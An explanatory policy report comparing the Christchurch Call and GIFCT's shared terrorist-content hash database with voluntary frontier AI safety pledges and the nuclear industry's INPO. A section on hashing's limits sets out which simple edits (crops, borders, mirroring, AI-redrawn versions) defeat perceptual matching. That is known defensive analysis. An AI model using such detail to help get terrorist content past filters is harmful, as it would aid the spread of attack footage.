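# The Christchurch Call and the shared terrorist-content database as a model for frontier AI safety commitments

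## The Christchurch attack, the pledges that followed and their AI counterparts

The Christchurch Call (the Call) is a voluntary pledge by governments and online companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand, and Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, launched it in Paris in May 2019. Two months earlier, a gunman had murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast the killing live on Facebook. An industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), does much of the practical work behind the Call. It runs a shared database of hashes, which are short codes computed from files. A company can use these hashes to recognise a copy of a video that another company has already identified, without the two exchanging the video.

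Ardern and others have since presented this arrangement as a model for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build those models have also made voluntary pledges, to the US government from 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and some of them have founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The terrorist-content pledges are more than seven years old, so they are some of the best evidence of how well such promises last. Some critics object that such coalitions give companies and governments power over speech without accountability. Others doubt that companies will keep a promise once it becomes expensive, unless the law requires them to.

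### The attack and the video

On 15 March 2019 an Australian gunman attacked worshippers at the Al Noor Mosque and the Linwood Islamic Centre. He later pleaded guilty to 51 murders and 40 attempted murders, and a court sentenced him to life in prison. According to the security news site HSToday, he streamed the first 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook, starting as he drove to Al Noor.

*Update on New Zealand*, by Facebook's deputy general counsel Chris Sonderby (2019), reports that the attacker's livestream was viewed fewer than 200 times during the broadcast and about 4,000 times in total before Facebook removed it. The first user report came 29 minutes after the stream began and 12 minutes after it ended. Before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Facebook removed the original within minutes of hearing from the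 New Zealand police, but by then removing it could do little to stop copies from spreading.

In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the attack video, and its software blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* quotes the company's own figure of roughly 300,000 copies that got past the filter and stayed up until Facebook found them. Sonderby did not say how many people saw those copies, and his numbers cover only Facebook's own services.

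Part of the explanation is technical. Facebook had hashed the original video so that its systems would catch anything visually similar, but some variants, such as recordings of a screen playing the video, were harder to detect, and the company had to add audio matching. It also shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies through GIFCT's database. Companies had the database on the day of the attack and used it, but they had no settled procedure for an attack in progress. The people who drafted the Call addressed that gap.

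### The Call

France held the G7 presidency in 2019, which made Macron a natural partner for Ardern and gave her a schedule of diplomatic meetings to work with. The two governments and the companies agreed a text in two months, and leaders and technology companies met in Paris on 15 May to adopt it. In *Christchurch Call to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online adopted*, New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) listed planned measures that included new tools to prevent uploads and a review of how companies' algorithms direct users.

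The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, in *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*, counted eight companies, 17 governments and the European Commission among the first signatories, and noted that civil society groups had concerns about the process. The companies were Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube. In a statement in Computerworld New Zealand's *Facebook, Google back 'Christchurch Call' in wake of terror attack*, companies backing the pledge promised to keep investing in detection, update their terms of use and be more open about what they remove. The United States did not join until 2021, under the Biden administration. Bronwyn Howell (2024) noted in *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call* that by March 2024 the Call was describing itself as a community of over 130 members, a total that includes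 civil society organisations as well as governments and companies.

The Christchurch Call is three pages long and contains 25 commitments: five for governments, seven for companies and 13 for both. Governments promise to work against the causes of extremism through education, media literacy and efforts to reduce inequality. They also promise to enforce existing laws against producing or spreading terrorist content, and to encourage news media to report attacks without amplifying them. On new rules, they promise only to "consider appropriate action", which could mean regulation, an industry standard or training for small companies.

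Companies made more definite commitments. They promise specific and transparent measures to prevent people from uploading terrorist and violent extremist content, and to remove it immediately and permanently if it is uploaded. For livestreaming, which the attacker used in March 2019, they promise immediate and effective measures, including ways to identify content for review in real time. They agree to report regularly, using a clear method, on the amount and type of this content they detect and remove. They also agree to let users appeal when their material is taken down or refused, and to review whether their algorithms drive people towards extremist material.

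The joint commitments are looser on the whole, but one of them has had large practical consequences. In it, governments and companies promise to develop processes for responding quickly and together after a terrorist event, which they foresee may require "a shared crisis protocol". They also promise to help smaller platforms, for instance with access to GIFCT's hashes, and to respect human rights throughout. Civil society's role is to advise on how to carry out the commitments, work for more transparency, and support users through appeals. In the final commitment, the parties acknowledge that they may wish to cooperate against "a broader range of harmful online content", so the scope was open to expansion from the beginning.

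The Christchurch Call sets no deadlines or penalties and appoints nobody to check compliance. It also does not define terrorist and violent extremist content, which has no universally accepted definition. The speed of the negotiation probably explains some of these omissions. Seventeen governments with different speech laws could sign within two months because the text let each apply its own.

The Call's text does not set up a governing board. New Zealand and France led the Call from the start. Ardern stayed on as New Zealand's special envoy after she stepped down as prime minister in January 2023, but New Zealand's government has since stopped funding the work. The Christchurch Call Advisory Network, a group of civil society organisations, advises the signatories on how they carry out the pledge but cannot compel them to follow its advice.

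### GIFCT before and after Christchurch

The large platforms were working together against terrorist content before the Call. Governments had been pressing them over Islamic State propaganda for several years, in Europe partly through the European Commission's EU Internet Forum, which the Call acknowledges among the steps already taken. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced that they would share hashes of terrorist images and videos, and in 2017 they founded GIFCT.

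The Christchurch attack changed GIFCT's form and enlarged its job. The companies that signed the Call promised to work together, "for instance by investing in and expanding the GIFCT", and they turned it from a consortium of its founders into an independent non-profit with its own staff. Its first year of independent operation was 2020, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. It also acquired an incident protocol, now called the Incident Response Framework, for alerting members and sharing hashes while an attack and its footage are still spreading. This sequence matters for anyone thinking of copying the model. The crisis produced political commitment and a reorganisation within months, but four companies had already built the database and the association under earlier, less dramatic pressure.

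Control of GIFCT rests mainly with its founders. GIFCT's *Governance* describes an Operating Board made up of three founding companies, Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft and YouTube, and up to two members elected each year by the wider membership. Twitter, now X, was the fourth founder and left in 2025. The elected seats are a recent addition, and Discord and Twitch won them for 2026. Meta chairs the board this year. The board also provides the operating budget, although GIFCT introduced compulsory membership dues in 2025 to spread the cost. Contributions from members and outside donors came to about $3.8 million in 2025, a small sum for an industry of this size.

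An Independent Advisory Committee has advised the board. Under its rules, civil society holds the chair and most seats, and governments and intergovernmental bodies hold a minority. Any government on the committee must belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states committed to human rights online. New Zealand and France have seats, which ties the committee to the Call. The European Union and the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate also have seats. The committee writes an annual report on GIFCT's priorities and past performance. It cannot overrule the board, and the board reviews and updates the committee's membership, so the companies have a say in who advises them.

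That structure is changing. GIFCT and its board announced a new model for working with outsiders on 2 October 2026 (GIFCT, *News & Updates*), and a new Independent Advisory Council followed in November. GIFCT (2026) said it wanted a body that was more flexible, integrated and driven by expertise, and that it was opening another elected seat on the board.

GIFCT's membership has grown from four companies in 2017 to 39 at the end of 2025 and 44 in November 2026. An applicant has to ban terrorist or violent extremist activity in its public rules, be able to handle user reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and publicly commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights. GIFCT staff help companies that fall short to meet these conditions, and three platforms produced their first transparency reports in 2025 while going through that process. The conditions have therefore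 had some effect on conduct, at least among small companies that wanted to join.

### The AI pledges

The first AI counterpart came on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups them under safety, security and trust. The companies promised red-teaming, in which their own staff and outside experts attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with hacking or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, control physical systems, or copy itself. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. For each significant new release, they would publish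 a report on its capabilities, limits and safety tests.

These White House commitments differ from the Call in two ways. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies also said they intended the commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House presented them as a first step towards binding obligations. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text doesn't explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find alarming results in thorough testing and release the model anyway without breaking its commitment to test.

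The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 partly filled that gap. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to them. Signatories outside the United States included Zhipu.ai in China, Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. A later revision of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added further organisations by February 2025. The central promise was that each company would publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France, explaining which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold.

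Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company undertakes to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it will keep risks below them, and to set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a stronger commitment than any in the Call, where no company agreed to withdraw a service it could not make safe. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate. It may also withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or expose commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It has to explain how external actors are involved in scrutiny, "if at all".

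The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest AI equivalent of GIFCT. The White House signatories had promised to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, which could also share information about emerging risks and attempts to get around safeguards. Five days later, on 26 July 2023, four signatories (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded one. They said in their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023) that it would advance safety research, technical evaluations and benchmarks, and build a public library of solutions. Microsoft is a founder of both organisations, as is Google through its subsidiary YouTube. GIFCT admits any platform that meets its criteria, from start-ups to Meta, while the Forum invited only organisations that develop frontier models. Ee and O'Brien observed that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing at the launch. They also thought the White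 House's endorsement might ease an existing worry that antitrust law could stop competitors from working together on safety.

The companies and governments behind the AI pledges were responding to harms they feared, not to a single disaster. Ee and O'Brien described American security officials who worried about how attackers might use future models to plan cyberattacks or interfere with elections, and senators who proposed examining whether advanced AI could help someone develop a biological weapon. In 2019 Facebook's engineers were looking for a particular video and could count the copies they caught. A company writing a safety framework has to describe a danger that may never have appeared and decide in advance how much of it to tolerate. If nothing terrible then happens, it is hard to tell whether the framework worked or the danger never existed.

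### Where the two worlds meet

AI companies have also joined the terrorist-content bodies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Call at a summit in Paris in November 2023, along with Discord and the video site Vimeo. In an interview for Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content*, Ardern said she expected AI to spot extremist content faster and often more reliably than human moderators, and to spare them some of the worst material. She also suggested that companies "crowd-source the red-teaming" of AI models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, conceded that his company had a lot to learn about suppressing terrorist content.

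Anthropic then joined GIFCT in 2025, as did TikTok, Roblox, Snap, GitHub and two others, and by the end of that year GIFCT had five members offering AI services. These memberships cover a narrow part of what AI companies do. A company that signs the Call makes promises about terrorist and violent extremist content, but not about thresholds for dangerous capabilities or withholding a model, which the Seoul commitments cover. The two areas still overlap, because generative AI directly affects the older system's main tool. At the time of the Paris summit, Axios reported a concern that terrorist groups could use AI to get their material past the platforms' automated filters, which depend on recognising content that someone has already hashed.

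## How the shared hash database and the incident protocol work

GIFCT's database holds two types of hash, cryptographic and perceptual. How well a platform's filter detects altered copies depends on which type it uses.

### Exact and approximate matching

A hash function always turns the same file into the same code. With a cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, the slightest change to the file produces a completely different code. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives the example of changing one pixel in an image. If two cryptographic hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical, so innocent files are hardly ever matched by mistake. The codes are also small and quick to compute. But files usually change as they are shared online. Sites compress videos or convert them to other formats, and users add captions.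 Any of these changes prevents an exact match.

Images that look nearly the same have nearly the same perceptual hash. Ofcom describes a simple version in which software converts an image to greyscale, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. The software averages the brightness of each square and writes 1 if the square is brighter than the image as a whole and 0 if it is darker. The 25 digits, in order, are the hash. Compressing the image hardly affects which squares are brighter than average, so few of the digits change.

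A computer compares two perceptual hashes by counting the positions at which they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. The company using the system picks a threshold and treats two hashes as a match if their distance is at or below it. The first hash in the table is the one Ofcom derives from its sample photograph, and the others are invented for illustration.

| Image | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
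|---|---|---|
| Original | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | 0 |
| Copy with a logo in one corner | 01000 01010 01010 01100 11000 | 4 |
| Innocent photograph | 01100 01011 11010 01011 11110 | 6 |
| Cropped copy | 11100 01110 00011 01101 10011 | 7 |

With a threshold of 4, the company catches the copy with the logo, misses the cropped copy and does not flag the innocent photograph. To catch the cropped copy, it has to raise the threshold to 7, which also flags the innocent photograph because it happens to have a similar arrangement of light and dark. Such false matches quickly become more likely as the threshold rises. If the bits of unrelated images were independent coin tosses, about one unrelated image in 2,200 would fall within 4 bits of the original, and about one in 46 would fall within 7.

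Longer hashes make accidental matches much rarer. PDQ, an image-hashing algorithm that Facebook released in August 2019, produces a 256-bit hash. It describes the picture as a combination of wave patterns, stored as a 16-by-16 grid of values, and sets each bit according to whether the corresponding value is above the median. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), which tested the algorithm for the Australian Federal Police, reports advice from PDQ's developers that two images are a confident match if their hashes differ by 30 bits or fewer. The hashes of two unrelated images should differ by about 128 bits.

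The PDQ hashes of unrelated photographs usually differ by far more than the matching threshold. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million photographs. The PDQ hashes differed by 128 bits on average, as intended, with a standard deviation of only about 8. The closest pair differed by just 10 bits, which would count as a match, but it may well have been two shots of the same scene, because only exact duplicates had been removed from the collection.

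Even a very low error rate matters on a large platform, because nearly everything people upload is innocent. Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads a day, and 1,000 of them are copies of terrorist content already in the database. On a strict setting, its software catches 600 of the copies and wrongly matches one innocent upload in 100,000. That is about 1,000 innocent files a day, more than the number of copies it catches. On a looser setting, it catches 900 copies but wrongly matches one innocent upload in 10,000, or about 10,000 files a day. The looser setting therefore catches 300 more copies but flags 9,000 more innocent files, and about 92% of everything it flags is a mistake.

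The false-match rate in that example is per upload, and the software compares each upload with the whole database. With 400,000 items, an error rate of one in 100,000 uploads means a single comparison can go wrong only about once in 40 billion times. A threshold that looks very safe for one pair of images can therefore produce frequent false matches when the database is large.

People have to catch those errors, or the company deletes legitimate files. Ofcom's *draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, which concerns intimate images shared without consent, advises companies to have staff check a larger share of matches when they set perceptual matching to catch as many copies as possible. The same reasoning applies to terrorist content, perhaps more strongly, because news reports and documentaries often reuse the same footage.

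Video needs a further step, because a copy can differ in its timing as well as its picture. Facebook's video algorithm, TMK+PDQF, converts every video to 15 frames a second, computes a description of each frame and combines these into averages over various periods. To compare two videos, it first runs a quick check of one kilobyte of data, which rules out most pairs, and then a slower comparison of 256 kilobytes on the rest. GIFCT has also added a method that measures the similarity of the text inside PDFs, which it uses for attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda.

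### From company A to company B

Suppose a moderator at company A finds a video in which a terrorist group films a killing. Company A deals with the video under its own rules, then checks whether it fits GIFCT's taxonomy, the rules for what may go into the database. Eligibility depends on who produced the material and what kind of behaviour it shows, and GIFCT has widened the taxonomy more than once. If the video qualifies, company A's software computes one or more hashes of it. The company can attach labels describing the content, any terrorist organisation behind it and the behaviour involved. It then sends the hashes and any labels to the database, but not the video or any information about the person who posted it.

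A week later, somebody uploads a copy to company B. Company B's software hashes the upload and looks for a match in the database. It uses the same algorithm as company A, because two algorithms almost always produce different codes for the same file. In the procedure GIFCT describes, company B then sends the match to a human reviewer, who confirms that it is the same video and applies company B's own policies.

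When company A adds a hash to the database, nothing happens automatically on any other service. Company B decides for itself what to do with a matching copy. It might delete the copy, or leave it up because it appears in a news report. It can also record in the database whether it agrees with company A's labels, although members seldom do. Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's technology director, explained in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* that the arrangement exists because members' policies, purposes and terms of service differ.

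This independence makes it much easier for companies with different rules to share one database. A company can contribute without agreeing to anyone else's definition of terrorism beyond the minimum in the taxonomy, and other companies don't have to repeat company A's mistakes. But GIFCT doesn't dictate how members use the hashes, so a company with few moderators could still repeat those mistakes if it chose to rely on company A's judgement and remove whatever matches.

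### Size and access

At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items, or nearly six hashes per item. The items were roughly 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts from PDFs.

One image or video can have many hashes. Members use different algorithms, so the same image may need an MD5 hash for a company that wants exact matches and a PDQ hash for one that wants approximate matches. An exact hash also covers only one version of a file, so every re-encoded copy needs another. People also keep altering footage to get it past the filters. In its report for 2024, GIFCT cited these attempts to explain why members were still adding hashes of attack footage. Nearly 91,000 hashes carry the label for the Christchurch attack alone, whereas Facebook had shared about 800 visually distinct versions in the days after it.

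The number of hashes grew by about 123,500 in 2025, but the number of distinct items stayed at about 408,000. Members may still have found new items, because GIFCT rounds its totals and members remove hashes as well as adding them. A company may remove a hash because it decides on review that the item doesn't fit the taxonomy, or because another member objects to the item. Privacy law also limits how long a company may keep the original file, and once the file is gone, the company may withdraw the hash because it can no longer check it.

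Only GIFCT and member companies that have completed an information-sharing agreement can use the database, and they must follow a code of conduct. Governments have no access, according to GIFCT's *FAQs*, and anyone with a question about specific content must ask the company concerned. GIFCT does not store the original files.

Joining GIFCT doesn't automatically connect a company to the database. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, but it named only 23 companies and services that were connected or connecting, and several of those share an owner (Facebook and Instagram, for example). They range from YouTube and Microsoft to the text-sharing site JustPaste.it. TikTok, Snap, Roblox and Anthropic, which all joined during 2025, were not on the list. GIFCT says the connected members are mainly services where users post their own material, so an AI company may have less use for the database.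 That hardly explains TikTok's absence, but TikTok may have joined too recently to be listed.

GIFCT says nobody can recreate the original image from a hash, which is part of the privacy case for sharing hashes. But Thorley noted signs that people could use AI systems to reverse-engineer some hashing algorithms, and he said the organisation needed to keep improving its security. The danger is more serious for perceptual hashes, which must preserve something of the image's appearance to work.

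### The incident protocol

Ordinary hash sharing has no deadline, but the incident protocol is for the hours after an attack. GIFCT and its members first exchange information informally about violent events that might lead to online material. In 2025 they discussed 113 such incidents, and GIFCT activated the protocol for 14 of them.

GIFCT (2025) announced a revised protocol on 24 September 2025, with three types of activation. None ranks above the others.

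- A Perpetrator Content Incident applies when an attacker or an accomplice has produced material directly related to the attack, such as a livestream of a murder, and that material is circulating online.
- A Digital Footprint Incident applies when the attacker had a significant online presence but did not produce any media as part of the attack.
- An Incident Advisory covers events where the facts are very unclear or there is no obvious end point. GIFCT can change it to one of the other types as more becomes known.

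Of the three, only the Perpetrator Content Incident connects to the database. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* explains that the companies on the Operating Board must formally approve its activation, with the executive director taking part if needed. After activation, GIFCT alerts its members, reviews the material and informs the relevant governments. Members can then add hashes of the attacker's video and related content under a label for that incident.

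In the other two types of activation, members exchange information about the event and GIFCT provides background research. After any activation, GIFCT sends members a bulletin about the incident and the ideology behind it, with practical details for moderators where it has them. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes the purpose of a Digital Footprint Incident as helping members discover the tactics attackers use on their platforms, which is closer to an intelligence briefing than to hash matching.

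GIFCT's response to a stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow, which the attacker livestreamed in December 2025, shows the whole sequence. According to GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event* (2025), GIFCT was already discussing the attack with members when it activated the protocol at 8:32 a.m. US Eastern time on 16 December. It alerted all its members, the Russian government and its own Independent Advisory Committee, and shared public information about the event and the attacker. Members added hashes while their own staff looked for copies of the footage and reviewed them.

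GIFCT closed the incident at 4:06 p.m. the next day, about 31 and a half hours after activating it. It cited the time since the attack and members' reports about attempts to upload new versions. Members could still add hashes after that, and GIFCT planned debriefs with members and outsiders. GIFCT said about 6,681 "visually distinct items" were added during the incident, while its annual report lists 6,652 hashes under the same label. The gap is small, but each item should have at least one hash, so GIFCT probably uses the two terms loosely. Its account also omits the hour of the attack, so readers can't work out how long the footage circulated before activation.

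GIFCT followed similar steps after an attack in Schongau, Germany, in July 2026. *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event* (GIFCT, 2026) reports that GIFCT alerted the German government and the advisory committee, and again used the time elapsed and members' feedback to decide when to close the incident.

GIFCT counted 35 activations from 2019 to the end of 2025, including its improvised response to Christchurch. Fourteen of them came in 2025. Only 13 of the 35 involved hash sharing, including those for the attacks in Halle in 2019 and Buffalo in 2022, and only two of those 13 were in 2025. GIFCT lists another 28 activations from the start of 2026 to 10 November, double the number for all of 2025, bringing the total to 63. Of the 28, ten were Perpetrator Content Incidents, seven were Digital Footprint Incidents and 11 were Incident Advisories.

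Part of that increase may come from more attacks, and part from the wider range of events that the protocol now covers. The counts also depend on how GIFCT classifies events after the fact. Its report for 2024 listed seven activations, including Mumbai and Aleppo, while its current list for that year has five and omits both. Ten Perpetrator Content Incidents in a little over ten months is a lot compared with 13 in almost seven years. That growth is harder to explain by a change of definition, because the old protocol had equivalent categories for footage that attackers produced.

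### What hashing cannot do

Hash matching works only after someone has found a file and hashed it. The database could not have stopped the Christchurch gunman's livestream, because no hash of the video existed while he was broadcasting. The same is true of the first minutes of every attack since. The system also cannot match other footage of the same event until someone hashes it separately, because a hash describes a whole image and not the people or objects in it. In Ofcom's example, two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may.

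Edited copies are the best-measured weakness of hash matching. McKeown and Buchanan altered 250,000 photographs with edits any user could make and compared each edited copy with its original. Their average results for PDQ, converted from proportions into bits, were as follows.

| Alteration | Average bits that differ, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Compression to 30% quality | 2 |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6 |
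| Small watermark | 26 |
| 5% cropped from each edge | 83 |
| 30-pixel black border | 101 |
| Mirror image | 127 |

At a threshold of 30 bits, compression and resizing rarely prevent a PDQ match, but a light crop or a plain border usually does. A mirror image matches the original no better than an unrelated picture would. Viewers would hardly notice most of these changes.

Dalins and colleagues found the same pattern in about 226,000 images from ten police investigations into child exploitation. PDQ matched 99.96% of images after a change of format, but missed just over half after the team added a large, opaque logo. It also failed on most cropped images, and removing less than 5% of the picture was enough to push the hash past the threshold. Computing extra hashes for rotated and flipped versions gave closer matches, but the closest still differed from a cropped copy by about 57 bits on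 average. To use them for cropped images, a company would need a threshold near 60, which would mean slower searches and more false matches. For video, TMK worked well after changes of format and size, but a five-second title screen at the start of a clip sharply reduced its ability to recognise the rest.

A company can respond by hashing every new version it catches. This works against copies that people pass along unchanged, and it is one reason the database has so many hashes for each item. It works less well against someone who makes a new version for every upload. McKeown and Buchanan cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues, who altered more than a million images to defeat several perceptual algorithms, including PDQ. To catch the altered images, a company would have had to set its threshold so loosely that it flagged an unacceptable number of innocent files. Ofcom adds that attackers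 can also alter a harmless image so that it matches a harmful one.

Generative AI makes it easy to produce new versions of terrorist content. In an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, GIFCT's executive director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, said that extremists have used it to alter terrorist content so that moderation systems fail to detect it, and that they can do this at scale. An image that a model has redrawn in a different style may carry the same message but have a completely different hash, and a newly generated propaganda video has no original in the database. Fink also said that many GIFCT members use AI to find harmful material. A classifier that sorts images by what they depict could in principle catch material nobody has hashed, but it would make its own errors, and companies cannot share its results as easily as they can share hashes.

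Some kinds of material have had little or no coverage. Thorley called audio a gap in 2023, and GIFCT has put audio analysis and shared protocols for links on the agenda of a members' group for 2026. Extremists often post a link on a large platform and keep the material elsewhere. The taxonomy allows members to share these links, but a link stops being useful once someone moves the file.

Finally, a hash only helps on services that check content against it. X was among the connected services at the end of 2024 but later left GIFCT. Many small sites have never joined. When a file-sharing site hosted an early copy of the Christchurch video, Facebook could not remove that copy or make the site look for it.

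## The case for using the Christchurch model for AI

Jacinda Ardern proposed the Christchurch Call as a model for AI in the Washington Post in June 2023. She was recommending the way its members work together, so the argument for copying the Call has little to do with hashes. In *There's a model for governing AI*, Ardern (2023) wrote that she was no AI expert and did not want to argue about the finer details of what oversight should include, but that she had strong views about how to develop it.

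### Ardern's argument

In a passage quoted by the NZ Herald, Ardern wrote that AI was evolving "too quickly for any single regulatory fix" and that solutions had to be dynamic and work across jurisdictions. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) gives the example that rules designed around GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4.

She also argues that nobody can manage the problem alone, and that the people who develop AI share the responsibility with governments. Governments, companies and academics were each looking for their own answers, and in the previous month the heads of OpenAI and Google had both put forward blueprints. Thomas explains that governments need the companies because much of what a regulator would have to know about training and safety tests is proprietary or in the heads of employees, who are hard to hire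 on government pay. Companies need partners too. Facebook could not make other sites remove the Christchurch video, and an AI company that holds back a risky model cannot stop a rival from releasing a similar one.

Ardern proposes a standing forum. She wrote that in 2019 existing structures and bureaucracies "weren't equipped to deal with this problem", so she and Macron built a new structure. Leaders met every year to set priorities, and a secretariat of French and New Zealand officials ran working groups in between. This allowed members to take up a new problem without negotiating a new agreement. For example, in the Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, companies and researchers tried to get better access to the data needed to prevent online radicalisation. Ardern said the work was also improving understanding of how AI and people interact.

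Finally, she claims that the model works. Her best evidence is the response to the 2022 attack in Buffalo, New York, when companies stopped the livestream within two minutes and quickly removed footage from many platforms. She credits the new crisis protocols for both, which is probably too generous because hash matching cannot catch a first broadcast. The shared protocol could help mainly with the copies that followed.

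Ardern's points about speed and scattered knowledge are good reasons to want a body that includes companies and can change its rules quickly. They don't settle whether joining should be voluntary, since a legislature could set up a similar body and require companies to join it.

### Why the body might sit outside government

In July 2024, New Zealand stopped funding the Call, which was becoming a non-profit funded by charities and technology companies. Rachel Wolbers, a consultant who used to work for Meta's Oversight Board, welcomed the change and argued for less government involvement in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding* (2024).

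Democratic governments, she argued, cannot easily ban speech that is offensive but lawful, and no national government can control what crosses its borders online. A body that governments do not dominate can look for solutions that work in many countries. She also thought New Zealand had done its part by bringing the members together and building trust among them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, and ICANN, which coordinates its domain names, both began as small government-run projects and later became independent. She also expected that if companies had to pay for the work, it would be easier to tell which ones wanted reform and which wanted publicity.

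Her point about borders applies well to AI, since people can use a model far from the country where a company built it. The point about speech is much weaker for AI. A government can order a company to test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon without banning lawful speech. Wolbers concedes that payment buys limited influence. Meta has given its Oversight Board more than $280 million but has implemented only 71% of the board's recommendations.

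Supporters also make the more modest argument that some coordination of this kind is better than none, and WIRED has reported that even most critics agree. That is a reason to keep such bodies going, even for those who think they hold too much power, but it doesn't show that they are better than a law.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The best precedent for a voluntary safety body comes from nuclear power. In 1979, after an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania damaged a reactor's fuel, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The commission President Carter had appointed to investigate the accident encouraged them to do so. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May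 2026. Every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member throughout, and there are now 22.

Each plant receives a major visit about every two years. Full reviews, traditionally by teams of 18 to 25 experts, alternate with visits by smaller teams whose size depends on how well the plant has performed. The inspectors examine areas including maintenance and fire protection, and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. Many inspectors work for other nuclear operators. INPO expected the industry to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, and those people also took what they learned back to their employers.

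At the end of an INPO visit, the plant gets a score from 1 to 5 and the company's chief executive hears the results in person. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, former INPO head James Ellis described this feedback as sometimes painful. If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's board, and INPO can eventually suspend its membership. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had dealt with particular safety problems. INPO had less authority at first. According to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it became stronger after senior executives reviewed the arrangement.

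INPO also has a system for learning from accidents and near misses. Members must report the most urgent events within six business days. INPO's staff analyse the reports and send every member recommendations if they find a serious problem that could occur elsewhere. At the two highest levels of alert, members must act on the recommendations, and inspectors later check whether the changes worked. GIFCT sends its members bulletins about attacks, but it does not tell them what to change.

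Companies accept all this because an accident at one plant can hurt every other operator. The title of the standard study, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the situation well. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, warned in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that a serious event at any plant, including a newcomer's, would cause trouble for the whole industry. The Fukushima accident in Japan contributed to Germany's decision to give up nuclear power, although no German operator had done anything wrong.

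The companies also have more immediate reasons to cooperate. INPO keeps its evaluation reports confidential but shares them with the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, so a bad score can raise a company's premiums. INPO can also rely on the NRC, which has legal powers over every plant. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it expects the company to report it to the NRC, and makes sure the NRC finds out if the company doesn't.

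INPO's results have been good. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since 1979. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that it had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But INPO has always worked alongside a regulator, so nobody can say how safe the plants would have been with INPO alone.

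INPO also has a much larger budget than GIFCT, despite having about half as many members. Its annual budget is about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, or roughly 29 times what GIFCT received in contributions in 2025. An AI body with GIFCT's budget could hardly run inspections like INPO's.

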